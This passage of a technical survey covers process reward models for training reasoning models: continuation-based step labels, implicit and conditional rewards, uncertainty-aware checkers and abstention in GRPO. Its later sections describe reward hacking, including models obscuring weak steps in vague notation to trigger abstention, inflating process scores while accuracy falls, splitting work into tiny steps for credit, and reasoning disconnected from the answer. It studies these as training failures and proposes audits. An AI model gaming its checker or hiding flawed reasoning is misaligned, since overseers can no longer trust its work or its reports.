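An override cancels a step's penalty because the model reached the right answer once, which may have been luck. A more careful trainer can have the model finish the solution many times from just before the rejected step and many times from just after it, then compare how often each set reaches the correct answer.

Take the contested rollout, whose third step the checker rejected. Suppose that 8 of 16 fresh continuations from the end of step 2 reach the right answer, and that 12 of 16 do so from the end of step 3. The rate rises from 0.50 to 0.75. When each rate comes from n continuations, the standard error of their difference is

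SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The standard error here is about 0.165, so the gain of 0.25 is about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence. If the step made no difference and the true rate were one half on both sides, a gain at least this large would still occur about 11% of the time. With 64 continuations on each side and the same two observed rates, the gain would be about 3 standard errors, and one at least that large would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

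If only 2 of 16 continuations succeed after the step, the rate has fallen by 0.375, or about 2.5 standard errors. This suggests that the original right answer was luck, and the penalty should probably stand. The count must exclude the original rollout, because the trainer chose to test it knowing that it had succeeded.

Small effects take many samples to detect. If a step raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.55, the trainer needs about 800 continuations from before the step and 800 from after it for the gain to reach two standard errors. Li and colleagues warn that a checker trained to reproduce the exact fraction from a small sample may learn the noise, so theirs learns a Beta distribution over success rates.

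### From success rates to step labels

Sampling dozens of continuations for every rejected step would slow training down, so researchers usually sample them in advance and train a step checker to predict the results. Math-Shepherd is the best-known early example. Under its hard label, a step passes if at least one of eight continuations reaches the correct answer. This is close to the standard behind an override, because a correct rollout is itself a successful continuation of every step it contains. A step with a one-in-eight success rate would pass about 66% of the time, while a valid step on a problem so hard that only one continuation in twenty succeeds would pass about 34% of the time.

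*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps with very few successful continuations tend to behave in training like wrong steps mislabelled as right. The few successes often have incidental causes, such as the model correcting itself later. This supports treating 2 successes in 16 continuations as luck, although the hard label would count the step as good.

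In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried labels that compare the success rates before and after a step. They point out that the hard label treats a step that raises the rate from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. One of their alternatives divides the later rate by the earlier one and calls the step good if the ratio exceeds a threshold. In the example above, the ratio is 1.5 when the rate rises to 12 of 16 and 0.25 when it falls to 2 of 16. Ratios are unreliable when successes are rare, since going from 1 success to 2 doubles the rate.

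Producing these labels takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution needs 80 continuations if the trainer samples eight per step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that building a checker this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training one on final answers.

### Useful steps and valid steps

A high success rate shows that a step is useful to the model that continues from it, but the step may still be invalid. If a model reliably catches and corrects the bad line 5x = 6x − 7 in the fraction problem, the success rate stays high after the mistake. An unsupported guess can score even higher. If the model writes that the answer must be 14, nearly every continuation will end in 14, and the step will show a large gain.

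A low rate can also mislead. Rollout D's valid but unusual set-up would look bad until the model learned to continue from it.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared continuation-based labels with human labels on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error, and found both problems. On problems that the sampling model rarely solved, the continuation-based labels tended to place the first error too early. Labels from a stronger model also placed errors too late, mostly on problems the model usually solved, because it could repair the mistake and still get the right answer.

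Using a better model for the continuations doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced hard labels with seven models of up to 32 billion parameters. The labels matched human judgments on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, and the largest model was not the best.

A checker trained on such labels can be good at picking right answers and poor at finding mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team used checkers to choose the best of eight solutions, the one trained on continuations averaged 65.9% accuracy and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. But the continuation-trained checker accepted only 54.4% of the fully sound solutions to ProcessBench's hardest problems, compared with 86.3% for the human-trained one. It accepted 91.2% on grade-school problems, where a model can usually finish from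 a valid step.

Researchers have proposed a correction for each kind of error. Xie and colleagues have a language model read the successful continuations and discount any that explicitly retract the step in question. If 7 of the 12 successes in the example retract step 3, only 5 of 16 continuations succeed without retracting it, and the apparent gain disappears. This correction raised agreement with human labels to between 66.7% and 69.3%. A checker trained on the corrected labels had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones) of 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4. Letting the checker then revise labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions raised the score to 57.4.

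Ding and colleagues correct for difficulty by dividing the success rate after a step by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the model solves a problem one time in eight, a valid step with the same success rate after it scores 1. Neither correction catches the unsupported guess, because continuations tend to keep it and its success rate is high.

### Step rewards learned from final answers

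Final answers can also correct the checker while the solution-writing model trains. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, call their method PRIME, but it has no connection with the benchmark of the same name from Wang and colleagues. It uses two copies of a language model. One stays fixed as a reference, and the other learns from solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is right. The reward for token yₜ is

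r(yₜ) = β log[π_φ(yₜ | earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier tokens)]

where π_φ is the probability from the trained copy, π_ref is the probability from the reference copy, and β is a scaling constant. Training raises the sum of these rewards for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest.

Yuan and colleagues, who introduced this kind of reward, proved that the running total at any point lies between the average reward of the reference model's continuations and the reward of the best one. Suppose an ideal checker separates right solutions from wrong ones by a total reward of 1, with β at 0.05, the value Cui and colleagues used. By Yuan and colleagues' formula, a step that moves the reference model's success rate from p₁ to p₂ then earns approximately β log(p₂/p₁), which is +0.020 for a rise from 8 of 16 to 12 of 16 and −0.069 for a fall to 2 of 16. In this ideal case, the implicit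 reward gives the before-and-after comparison without the need to sample any continuations.

Cui and colleagues add these step rewards to a final-answer advantage, so a rejected step can still be penalized when the final answer is correct. They compared this method with training on final answers alone, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. After 240 training steps, average accuracy over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks was 41.0% with implicit step rewards and 36.9% without. The method needed only 40% as many training steps to reach the same reward on the training problems. Each training step took about 28% longer, but training was still roughly twice as fast overall.

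Updating the checker mattered a great deal. A fixed checker trained on 500,000 additional solutions began with high accuracy but lost it as the solution-writing model changed, while checkers that kept learning from new rollouts became more accurate. This could help with unfamiliar methods, because if a checker wrongly rejects a new method that produces right answers, training on those results will raise the scores it gives the method. The same update would also raise its scores for solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

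Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) ties step scores to the answer more explicitly. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a checker to predict h(t), the probability that step t puts the solution into a wrong state given that no earlier step has done so. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The step's reward is log(1 − h(t)), and the predicted chance of a right answer is the product

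S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Suppose the five factors for the contested rollout are 0.98, 0.95, 0.25, 0.97 and 0.98. The predicted chance of a right answer is about 22%, and the third step has a reward of −1.39, by far the lowest. No reward can exceed zero, so a model can't raise its total by adding more steps. This may be one reason CRM resisted the repetition that ruined training with two other step checkers.

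The next table gives average accuracy over the paper's six mathematics benchmarks after training a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step checker | 36.9% |
| Final answers | 43.7% |
| Implicit step rewards and final answers | 44.5% |
| CRM | 48.5% |
| CRM and final answers | 49.7% |

Training with CRM did better than training with final-answer checks, even though CRM used no such checks while the solution-writing model trained. Nearly half of that lead comes from AIME 2024, where the CRM-trained model solved 13 of 30 questions and the other model solved 9.

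CRM still learned from answers before that stage because its training data came from Math-Shepherd. In effect, its labels also contain an override. A solution with a right answer can't have entered a wrong state as CRM defines it, so training pushes the checker to accept every step, including both sign errors in rollout C. For solutions with wrong answers, the checker also learns where the first error occurred. When it was trained without those locations, only on whether each solution was right or wrong, its choices among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem were right 38.2% of the time, below the 44.8% for a majority vote. Adding locations for a tenth of the available data raised accuracy to 47.6%, and adding all of them raised it to 56.6%.

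### Learning to check steps from answer verdicts

TIPS, the method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, gets much more from labels that cover only the final answer by having the checker reason in writing. The checker reads a problem and a solution, writes an analysis, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, but checking steps carefully should improve the checker's predictions, so training should encourage it.

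The paper retrained several earlier methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and tested them on ProcessBench:

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 63.8 |
| Implicit step rewards | 41.5 |
| SCAN (continuation-based labels) | 61.7 |
| TIPS | 77.7 |

TIPS used only 3,200 solutions. It raised the F1 of a version of the model that reasons longer from 60.3 to 85.2, ahead of Claude-4.7-Opus at 79.3 and GPT-5.4-Instruct at 79.4. The model's Instruct version improved less. Two annotators examined 60 of its outputs and found that it had identified the correct first error in 47 and explained it accurately in 38.

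Ordinary final-answer training on mathematics problems left the same model's ProcessBench score at 62.8, so better problem-solving doesn't explain the improvement. Most of the improvement depended on the written analysis, since a version that produced only labels gained 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the full method.

Cui and colleagues' method improved training even though the implicit checker scored low. Evidently, a reward can help a model reach right answers without reliably locating mistakes.

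The TIPS paper also gives a lower bound on how much the checker's analysis must reveal about the steps:

information about step validity ≥ U − E − L

U is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct before the checker reasons, E is the uncertainty implied by the checker's error rate, and L is the uncertainty that remains when the validity of every step is known. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and the checker can't tell them apart without reasoning. Then U is 1 bit. If 10% of its predictions are wrong, E is about 0.47 bits. If step validity fully determines whether the answer is correct, L is zero and the checker's analysis must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps.

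Solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step weaken this guarantee. Suppose they make up 26.28% of solutions with right answers, the share Ye and colleagues found, and the location of an error gives no clue to whether the final answer is still correct. L is then about 0.47 bits, and the bound falls below 0.1. The checker might still learn to judge steps well, but the bound is now too low to give much reason to expect it.

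During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting whether answers were right, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The paper suggests that the model had learned a shortcut for judging answers. On tasks for software agents, where success depends less directly on individual steps, TIPS raised average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

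### Can a checker taught by answers contradict one?

Yang and colleagues observe that continuation-based labels still depend on the final answer. This makes the evidence circular on any single problem. If the reference answer is wrong, sound continuations fail the final check, and the valid steps before them get low success rates. A checker trained on those rates may reject the same steps. Its rejections would agree with the final check but add no independent evidence, because both depend on the same wrong answer.

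Training on many problems partly reduces the circularity. Most solutions that contain a sign error end in a wrong answer, so a checker can learn that sign errors are bad. It can then reject the one in rollout C, even though a second mistake canceled it. As long as C was not in the training data, its right answer did not influence that rejection.

Judging a step by how often it leads to a correct answer catches only flaws that usually lead to wrong answers. Outcome labels don't train the checker to reject a bad habit that usually succeeds, such as guessing a general rule from small cases. A checker trained only on final answers is therefore worst at catching the repeatable shortcuts that an override is most likely to reinforce.

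TIPS has an advantage because its model could already find many errors before outcome training. The model may recognise an unjustified guess from its earlier training on text, even if such guesses often succeed. But the outcome reward doesn't protect that ability, as the decline of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows. The ProcessBench results also don't list flawed solutions with correct final answers separately, so they can't show whether TIPS improves the rejections that an override would cancel.

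A second judge can supply some of the missing independence. In the Qwen study, Zhang and colleagues kept a training solution only if the continuation-based labels and a separate language model agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of 860,000 solutions. A checker trained on these clearly outperformed one trained on all the continuation-based labels and did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the language model's labels. Requiring agreement filters out many mistakes made by only one of the two methods. But both methods would still wrongly reject a valid but unfamiliar step if the sampling model couldn't continue from it and the judge didn't recognise it.

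## Step rewards that abstain on unfamiliar steps

If a step checker can estimate how reliable each of its scores is, a trainer can respond to an unreliable score in three ways. It can lower the step's reward (pessimism), withhold the verdict (abstention), or raise the reward because the step may be better than it looks (optimism).

The choice matters most for valid but unusual steps, like the set-up in rollout D. Pessimism would penalise D more than an ordinary rejection does. Optimism would protect D, but it would also reward the model for producing anything the checker can't judge, and overly generous checkers did the most damage in the exact-score experiment described earlier. Abstention leaves D to be scored by the final check.

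### When withholding beats guessing

The usual rule for this choice comes from C. K. Chow, whose 1970 work Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, cite among the earlier research on confidence and selective prediction. Chow's rule compares the expected cost of each action. Let p be the probability that a step is valid, let every wrong verdict cost 1, and let every abstention cost d. Rejecting the step costs p on average, because the rejection is wrong whenever the step is valid. Accepting it costs 1 − p. Abstaining is the cheapest option when

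d < p < 1 − d

When d is 0.1, the checker should give a verdict only if it is at least 90% sure. When d is 0.5 or more, it should never abstain, because a guess has an expected penalty of at most 0.5.

The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. If a trainer thinks that penalising a valid step is four times as bad as rewarding a flawed one, the lower limit becomes d/4. With d at 0.1, the checker should then reject a step only if the chance that it is valid is below 2.5%.

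In reinforcement learning, the harm done by abstaining depends on the final check. The step keeps the advantage set by the final answer, so a flawed step gets a positive advantage if the answer is right, and a valid step gets a negative one if the answer is wrong. Abstaining does almost no harm when a Lean proof compiles, but it does much more when a program passes weak public tests like TACO's.

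### BetaPRM

Li and colleagues' checker, BetaPRM, outputs both a success estimate and a measure of its reliability. It learns from partial solutions that a model has continued 16 times each. An ordinary checker learns to output the share of continuations that succeeded. BetaPRM instead outputs a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is.

Two numbers describe the curve. The mean μ is the estimated prefix success rate and serves as the usual step score. The concentration κ measures how tightly the curve clusters around μ. BetaPRM computes both at a marker after each step. It computes μ from the relative probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No", and a small added layer computes κ from the model's internal state.

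In training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve assigned to the observed count. If K of N continuations succeeded, that probability is

p(K) = C(N, K) · B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β)

where α = μκ, β = (1 − μ)κ, C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N, and B is the Beta function. This is called the Beta-Binomial distribution. The table shows what it gives for a step with μ = 0.3.

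| Successes out of 16 | Probability if κ = 4 | Probability if κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, close to the estimate | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| 12, far from the estimate | 2.3% | 0.1% |

The higher κ reduces the loss from 2.43 to 1.70 when 5 continuations succeed, but increases it from 3.77 to 6.81 when 12 succeed. Because high confidence raises the loss on a bad estimate more than it lowers the loss on a good one, BetaPRM learns to keep κ low for the kinds of step it predicts poorly.

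A second term in the loss strengthens this effect by penalising κ in proportion to the gap between μ and the observed success rate. It does not adjust μ. Removing this term from one of the four models lowered its average accuracy at selecting answers from 36.7% to 35.6%.

The standard deviation of the curve gives a convenient measure of doubt:

σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

Suppose BetaPRM gives μ = 0.3 to both the set-up in D and the sign error in C. Its training data included many sign errors but few set-ups like D's, so κ is 50 for the sign error and 4 for the set-up.

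| | D's valid set-up | C's sign error |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration κ | 4 | 50 |
| Spread σ | 0.205 | 0.064 |
| Pessimistic score, μ − σ | 0.095 | 0.236 |
| Optimistic score, μ + σ | 0.505 | 0.364 |
| Abstaining when σ exceeds 0.15 | No verdict | 0.3 |

Pessimism scores the valid step lower than the mistake. Optimism reverses the order but raises both scores. Abstention removes the verdict on D and keeps the one on C, as a trainer who could see both solutions would want.

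Chow's rule gives the same result here. If a rejection means that the true success rate is below one half, the chance of a mistaken rejection under the curve is about 18% for D's set-up and 0.2% for C's sign error. With d = 0.1, the checker should withhold the first verdict and give the second. But the two tests can disagree. A step with μ = 0.5 and κ = 1,000 has a spread of only 0.016, so a limit on σ would keep its score, while Chow's rule would withhold a verdict because either one would have a 50% chance of being wrong.

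### Discounting uncertain solutions

Li and colleagues used σ to discount solutions, not to abstain. To choose among 16 finished solutions to a problem, they averaged each solution's μ values and subtracted a penalty proportional to its share of steps with a high σ. They set the threshold for a high σ so that 10% to 30% of steps exceeded it. On four image-reasoning benchmarks, this method beat an ordinary checker by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the underlying model.

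BetaPRM was not clearly better than the ordinary checker at finding wrong steps. On a benchmark with human step labels, its F1 score ranged from 0.6 points lower to 1.2 points higher. The selector's advantage may come partly from its two adjustable settings, which the ordinary checker lacks.

The discount could easily work against novel solutions. Suppose a ten-step solution has an average μ of 0.85, but three of its steps are unfamiliar and exceed the limit on σ. With a penalty weight of 1, within the range Li and colleagues tried, its score falls to 0.55. A conventional solution with an average of 0.60 and no uncertain steps would score higher.

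This discount does limited harm when a program chooses among finished solutions, since another of the 16 may also be right. In training, it would make the model less likely to use the unfamiliar method again, so the checker would have fewer examples of the method to learn from in later rollouts.

Some evidence suggests that κ adds useful information. Li and colleagues also used BetaPRM to decide when to stop sampling solutions and which partial solutions to redo. When they replaced it with an ordinary checker and measured doubt as √(μ(1 − μ)), accuracy fell by 0.7 to 3.6 points. Part of that drop may come from differences in μ, because the two versions used different checkers.

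### Quantile calibration

A checker can also indicate uncertainty by giving a range. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses quantile calibration, which trains a checker to output several estimates, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The loss for the 10% estimate penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so training settles on a value that the true rate should exceed about nine times in ten.

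The lowest estimate could serve as a pessimistic reward and the highest as an optimistic one. A wide gap between them could trigger abstention. Park and colleagues mention recognising when to say "I don't know" as a possible use, but their method uses the lower estimate to decide how many solutions to sample. A model needs 7 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one right answer if each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and 45 if each succeeds 5% of the time, so an inflated estimate would stop the sampling much too early.

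The calibration data must come from the model whose success rate the checker is predicting. That model keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so a trainer would have to repeat the calibration or accept estimates that gradually go out of date.

### BayesianPRM

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. A checker may have seen too little data to predict well, even for the model that produced its training labels. It may also predict badly because the model it is now scoring is weaker or stronger than the one that produced the labels. Qiao and colleagues argue that BetaPRM addresses only the first problem and quantile calibration only the second.

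The checker BayesianPRM has 20 small scoring units attached to one language model. A second network learns from separate data how much weight to give each unit for a given step. BayesianPRM then multiplies each unit's weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that unit's score, and takes the weighted average of the scores.

The last adjustment gives lower scores much more weight. If two equally trusted units give scores of 0.3 and 0.5, the lower score gets 98% of the weight and the result is 0.304. If both give 0.4, the result is 0.4. Disagreement among the units therefore lowers the reward, and they are most likely to disagree on unfamiliar steps. A trainer who preferred abstention could instead withhold the verdict when the units disagree.

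Qiao and colleagues compared several checkers on four image-reasoning benchmarks. The Brier score in the table below is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed success rates, so lower is better. Temperature scaling is a simpler correction that adjusts all scores with one constant.

| Checker | Calibration data from the tested model? | Brier score | Accuracy when choosing from 16 solutions |
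|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checker | No | 0.209 | 54.96% |
| BetaPRM | No | 0.225 | 55.65% |
| BayesianPRM | No | 0.173 | 56.50% |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 0.260 | 54.47% |
| Quantile calibration | Yes | 0.167 | 56.01% |
| BayesianPRM | Yes | 0.123 | 56.75% |

BayesianPRM did best in both comparisons, though its lead in accuracy was small. Results on individual benchmarks often varied by half a point or more between training runs. Removing the pessimistic adjustment lowered its accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, so pessimism seems to help when the task is to choose a finished solution.

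BetaPRM selected better answers than the ordinary checker even though its success estimates were less accurate. This is possible because selecting an answer only requires ranking the candidates correctly. Abstention compares a number with a fixed limit, so the number itself must be accurate. The Brier score evaluates μ but not κ, so it leaves open how well σ would identify the verdicts to withhold.

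### Disagreement among written critiques

Some step checkers write out an analysis before giving a verdict, and a program can sample that analysis several times. CoT Entropy, the method of Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, has the checker write ten critiques of a step, each ending in a "yes" or "no" on whether the step contains an error. If p is the overall probability of "yes" across the critiques, the entropy is

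H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the verdicts split evenly and about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 or 0.1.

The test used 1,152 steps from the human-labelled solutions of Lightman and colleagues, with Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct as the checker. Of these steps, 129 contained an error. The checker's accuracy was 77.4% and its F1 score was 0.40. These figures imply that it rejected roughly 300 steps, about 70% of which were correct.

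Abstaining could help a checker this unreliable a lot, but entropy identified its mistakes only moderately well. A randomly chosen mistaken verdict had higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If the entropies of right and wrong verdicts followed bell curves of equal width, an entropy limit that withheld 30% of the right verdicts would withhold about 55% of the wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 77% for all verdicts to about 84% for those that remained.

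Entropy can be high because every critique is unsure, or because some confidently find an error while others confidently find none. Ye, Melo and colleagues separated these two sources and found that disagreement between critiques flagged mistakes almost as well as total entropy. They took this to suggest that most of the mistakes they could identify came from gaps in the checker's knowledge, not from ambiguous labels. An unfamiliar step might well produce this kind of disagreement, but the method would miss the step if all ten critiques misread it in the same way.

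The experiments with BetaPRM, quantile calibration, BayesianPRM and CoT Entropy concern how to judge, choose or sample solutions. None used the uncertainty estimates to train the model that writes the solutions, and Ye, Melo and colleagues explicitly leave that to future work.

### Recording an abstention in GRPO

A training program usually expects a number for every step. GRPO, like any other method that compares scores within a group, treats a zero as a low score rather than a neutral one.

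For example, the checker accepted 12 of the 20 steps in the group containing the clean, contested, late-error and early-error rollouts, so the mean step score is 0.6. Suppose a training rule starts with the advantage from the final check and adds half the difference between the step's score and the group's mean. The third step of the contested rollout starts with an advantage of +1.

| Treatment of the contested third step | Advantage |
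|---|---|
| Rejection, scored as 0 | +0.70 |
| Abstention recorded as 0 | +0.70 |
| Abstention recorded as 0.5 | +0.94 |
| Abstention left out of the mean, with no adjustment | +1.00 |
| Acceptance, scored as 1 | +1.18 |

Recording the abstention as a score of 0 penalises the step exactly as a rejection would. A score of 0.5 is neutral only if it equals the group's mean, and many checkers give most steps much higher scores than that. The program should instead compute the mean from the judged steps alone, subtract it from their scores, and then set the abstained step's adjustment to zero, which neither rewards nor penalises the step.

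A rule that gives each rollout a single process score should also leave abstained steps out of the average. The contested rollout has four accepted steps and one abstention, so its average should be 4/4, not 4/5. If the other three rollouts were clean and all four answers were right, a score of 4/5 would bring back the −1.73 penalty that weighted sums can produce.

Adding up step scores, as the step-scored version of GRPO does, can also penalize a rollout for an abstention. Even with the abstention handled correctly, the opening step would have an advantage of +3.82 in the clean rollout and +3.06 in the contested one, because an accepted step adds 0.76 and an abstained step adds nothing. Averaging over the judged steps removes this difference. If the checker abstains on every step, the rollout should get the group's mean process score, which leaves only its advantage from the final check.

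Abstention, done properly, leaves the judgment of a step to the final check. In a correct rollout, this works like an override that applies only to doubtful verdicts. Among the four algebra solutions, D would keep its full advantage of +0.58, while a confident rejection could still lower C's.

In a wrong rollout, abstention can hurt a valid step. The third step of the late-error rollout is valid, and under the rule in the table its advantage is −0.80 if the checker accepts it and −1 if the checker abstains. If every rollout in the group fails, an abstained step gets an advantage of zero. A group would therefore not reinforce a new method until at least one rollout had reached the right answer.

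### Confidence weights in training

*AdaptEvo* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does use a measure of confidence in training. It trains a model for content moderation. The model reads a post and a set of written rules, looks up further evidence, and decides whether the post breaks a rule. The reference label is a quality-control reviewer's decision, which is often debatable. The four human labels disagreed in 20.9% of the 3,395 training cases, and a language model judged that the evidence and rules did not clearly support the reference label in 33.1%.

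AdaptEvo trains with GRPO on the reward

R = αO + (1 − α)S

minus penalties for misusing the tools. O measures agreement with the reference label, and S is a process score for the use of evidence and rules. The weight α is 0.9 times a confidence value C, which combines the agreement between the human labels with the support that the language model found. A unanimous, well-supported label gives α = 0.9. A label with a three-to-one split and ambiguous support gives α of about 0.32, so the process score counts for roughly twice as much as the label.

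Wan and colleagues tested the models on later cases, for which the moderation rules had changed:

| Training | Exact label correct | Correct on whether a rule was broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| Reference labels only | 51.9% | 65.2% |
| Reference labels only, doubtful cases removed | 52.9% | 65.5% |
| Fixed mixture, best result for each measure | 54.8% | 66.2% |
| Confidence-weighted mixture | 55.2% | 67.3% |

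On exact labels, the confidence-weighted mixture beat training on reference labels alone by 3.3 points, but a fixed mixture gained 2.9 points over the same baseline. Varying the weight helped more on the simpler decision, where it added 1.1 points. On cases from the same period as the training data, the best fixed mixture did slightly better on exact labels. These are single runs, so they give only modest support for adjusting the weight case by case.

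AdaptEvo's confidence is in the reference label, not the step checker. When the label is doubtful, it gives the outcome less weight and lets the process score dominate, which is the reverse of step-level abstention.

Reversing the method is difficult because a step checker's confidence would vary between rollouts. In AdaptEvo, all rollouts for a case share the same confidence and therefore the same weight. If S is the process score and w is its weight, a right answer earns 1 − w(1 − S) and a wrong one earns wS. For a right answer with S = 0.6, lowering w from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.96. A correct but poorly rated solution would earn more if the checker were less confident about it.

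AdaptEvo discards the whole group of rollouts if the checker still fails to return a process score after several tries, so that the missing score does not count as a zero. This is reasonable for rare technical faults but would be wasteful for abstentions. If the checker abstained independently on one rollout in ten, training would lose about 57% of groups of eight, including those with unfamiliar methods.

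### Checkers that are confidently wrong

Abstention protects a valid step only if the checker is unsure about it. BetaPRM may confidently reject a valid step because it learns how often a model succeeds after a step, not whether the step is valid. Suppose the model that produces the training data cannot continue from set-ups like D's, and all 16 continuations fail. With a uniform prior on the success rate, 16 failures would give μ of about 0.06 and σ of about 0.05. That confidence is justified as a prediction about the model, but not as a judgment of the algebra. With a limit of 0.15 on σ, the checker would not abstain, and the rejection would stand.

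A fixed limit on σ also works poorly when μ is close to 0, because the formula then makes σ small even if κ is low. With κ = 4, σ stays below 0.15 for every step with μ below about 0.13, so the harshest scores would always count in full. A trainer could avoid this by setting the limit on κ instead.

Checkers become less accurate on unfamiliar problems. When Qiao and colleagues left one set of geometry problems out of a checker's training data, its errors on that set were substantially larger than on a familiar one. Park and colleagues found that two existing checkers tended to overestimate success, especially on difficult competition problems unlike their training data. Checkers that overestimate success accept too much, so making them more pessimistic is a sensible correction. But these results don't show how checkers treat a valid but unfamiliar method on an ordinary problem, where the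 concern is wrongful rejection.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) provides more direct evidence of misplaced confidence, though in final answers. One model defends its answer to a multiple-choice question while another challenges it. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the challenger accepts it and the first model never changed it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one pair of Claude models gave high-confidence answers to 77% of the questions. Of those answers, 84.2% were right, about 30 points more than on the remaining questions.

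On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the accepted answers were sometimes no more accurate than the others, or even less accurate, with weaker pairs of models. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to challengers working beyond their knowledge. If step checkers fail in the same way, abstention would be least dependable on the problems where unfamiliar methods matter most.

A checker's mistakes may also cluster within a solution. Lin and colleagues found that errors were linked across the steps of real agent runs, and showed that reliable confidence for single steps does not guarantee reliable confidence for a whole run. If each of two steps is valid 80% of the time, both are valid 64% of the time when they are independent, but 80% of the time when they are always either both valid or both invalid. Similarly, a checker may misjudge every step that uses a method unfamiliar to it. The average rate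 of confident mistakes could then be low even if almost every rejection is wrong in a few solutions.

Before using abstention, a trainer could test the checker on valid solutions, some by familiar methods and some by unfamiliar ones. For each group, the trainer would measure the share of wrongful rejections that the checker would withhold by abstaining.

### Steps written to trigger abstention

Abstention also gives a model a reason to write steps the checker can't assess. In the GRPO example, a flawed step in a correct rollout earns +0.70 if the checker rejects it and +1.00 if the checker abstains. In wrong rollouts, abstention also removes the extra penalty for a rejected step. A clear and valid step still earns the most, at +1.18, so the incentive applies mainly to steps the checker would otherwise reject. A model might learn to describe a weak inference vaguely or in unusual notation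 while writing the rest of the solution clearly.

AdaptEvo provides the nearest evidence, though it concerns a lenient checker, not abstention. In two training runs, the average process score climbed to nearly 0.98 while agreement with the reference labels fell from 0.569 to 0.455 in one run and from 0.615 to 0.464 in the other. A third run improved on both measures. Wan and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with the model exploiting the process score, but the runs differed in starting models and scoring instructions, so the cause is uncertain. The VPPO model that split its work into tiny steps to collect more partial credit is a clearer case of a model adapting its writing to the scoring rule.

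A small penalty for each abstention would weaken the incentive. It would correspond to d in Chow's rule, and it would have to be smaller than the penalty for a rejection, or the checker might as well reject the step. But it would equally penalize honest use of an unfamiliar method, which brings back a mild form of pessimism.

Auditing a sample of the abstentions would distinguish the two cases better. Suppose a stronger checker or a person examines one abstained step in ten and penalises it only if it is flawed. The penalty would have to be more than ten times the penalty for a rejected step, so that hiding a flaw lowers the reward more on average than having it rejected. A valid step would not be penalised as long as the auditor recognised it as valid. A rising share of flawed steps in the audits during training would also be an early sign that the model had learned to exploit abstentions.

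## Whether overrides and abstention make reasoning opaque again

Researchers began scoring steps partly so that training would reward reasoning that people can read and endorse. When the final answer is right, an override rewards steps that a checker rejected, and abstention rewards steps that a checker could not judge. Both might therefore bring back the opaque reasoning that step scores were meant to prevent, depending on what "opaque" means.

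Reasoning is *illegible* when a reader cannot follow the steps. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning that includes the line "Ear illusions" among stray quotation marks.

Reasoning is *disconnected* when the written steps did not produce the answer. For example, a model that has memorized 14 as the answer to the fraction problem could write tidy algebra that doesn't affect its final answer.

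Rewards are *unexamined* when the trainers cannot tell what they rewarded. If rollout C earns +0.58 and the program doesn't record the rollout's two sign errors, the trainers know only that training reinforced a right answer.

A solution can have one of these problems without the others. Rollout C contains mistakes, but anyone who knows algebra can read it and find them. A disconnected solution may be clear and valid throughout. A trainer may know that a model's reasoning is gibberish and still reward it because the answers are right.

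### The argument from process supervision

The worry comes from *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought. They distinguish systems that people trust because of how they work from systems that people trust because of their results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, is of the second kind. One of its parts looks like a model of the game, but training adjusts all the parts together to win, so that part need not represent anything a person would recognise.

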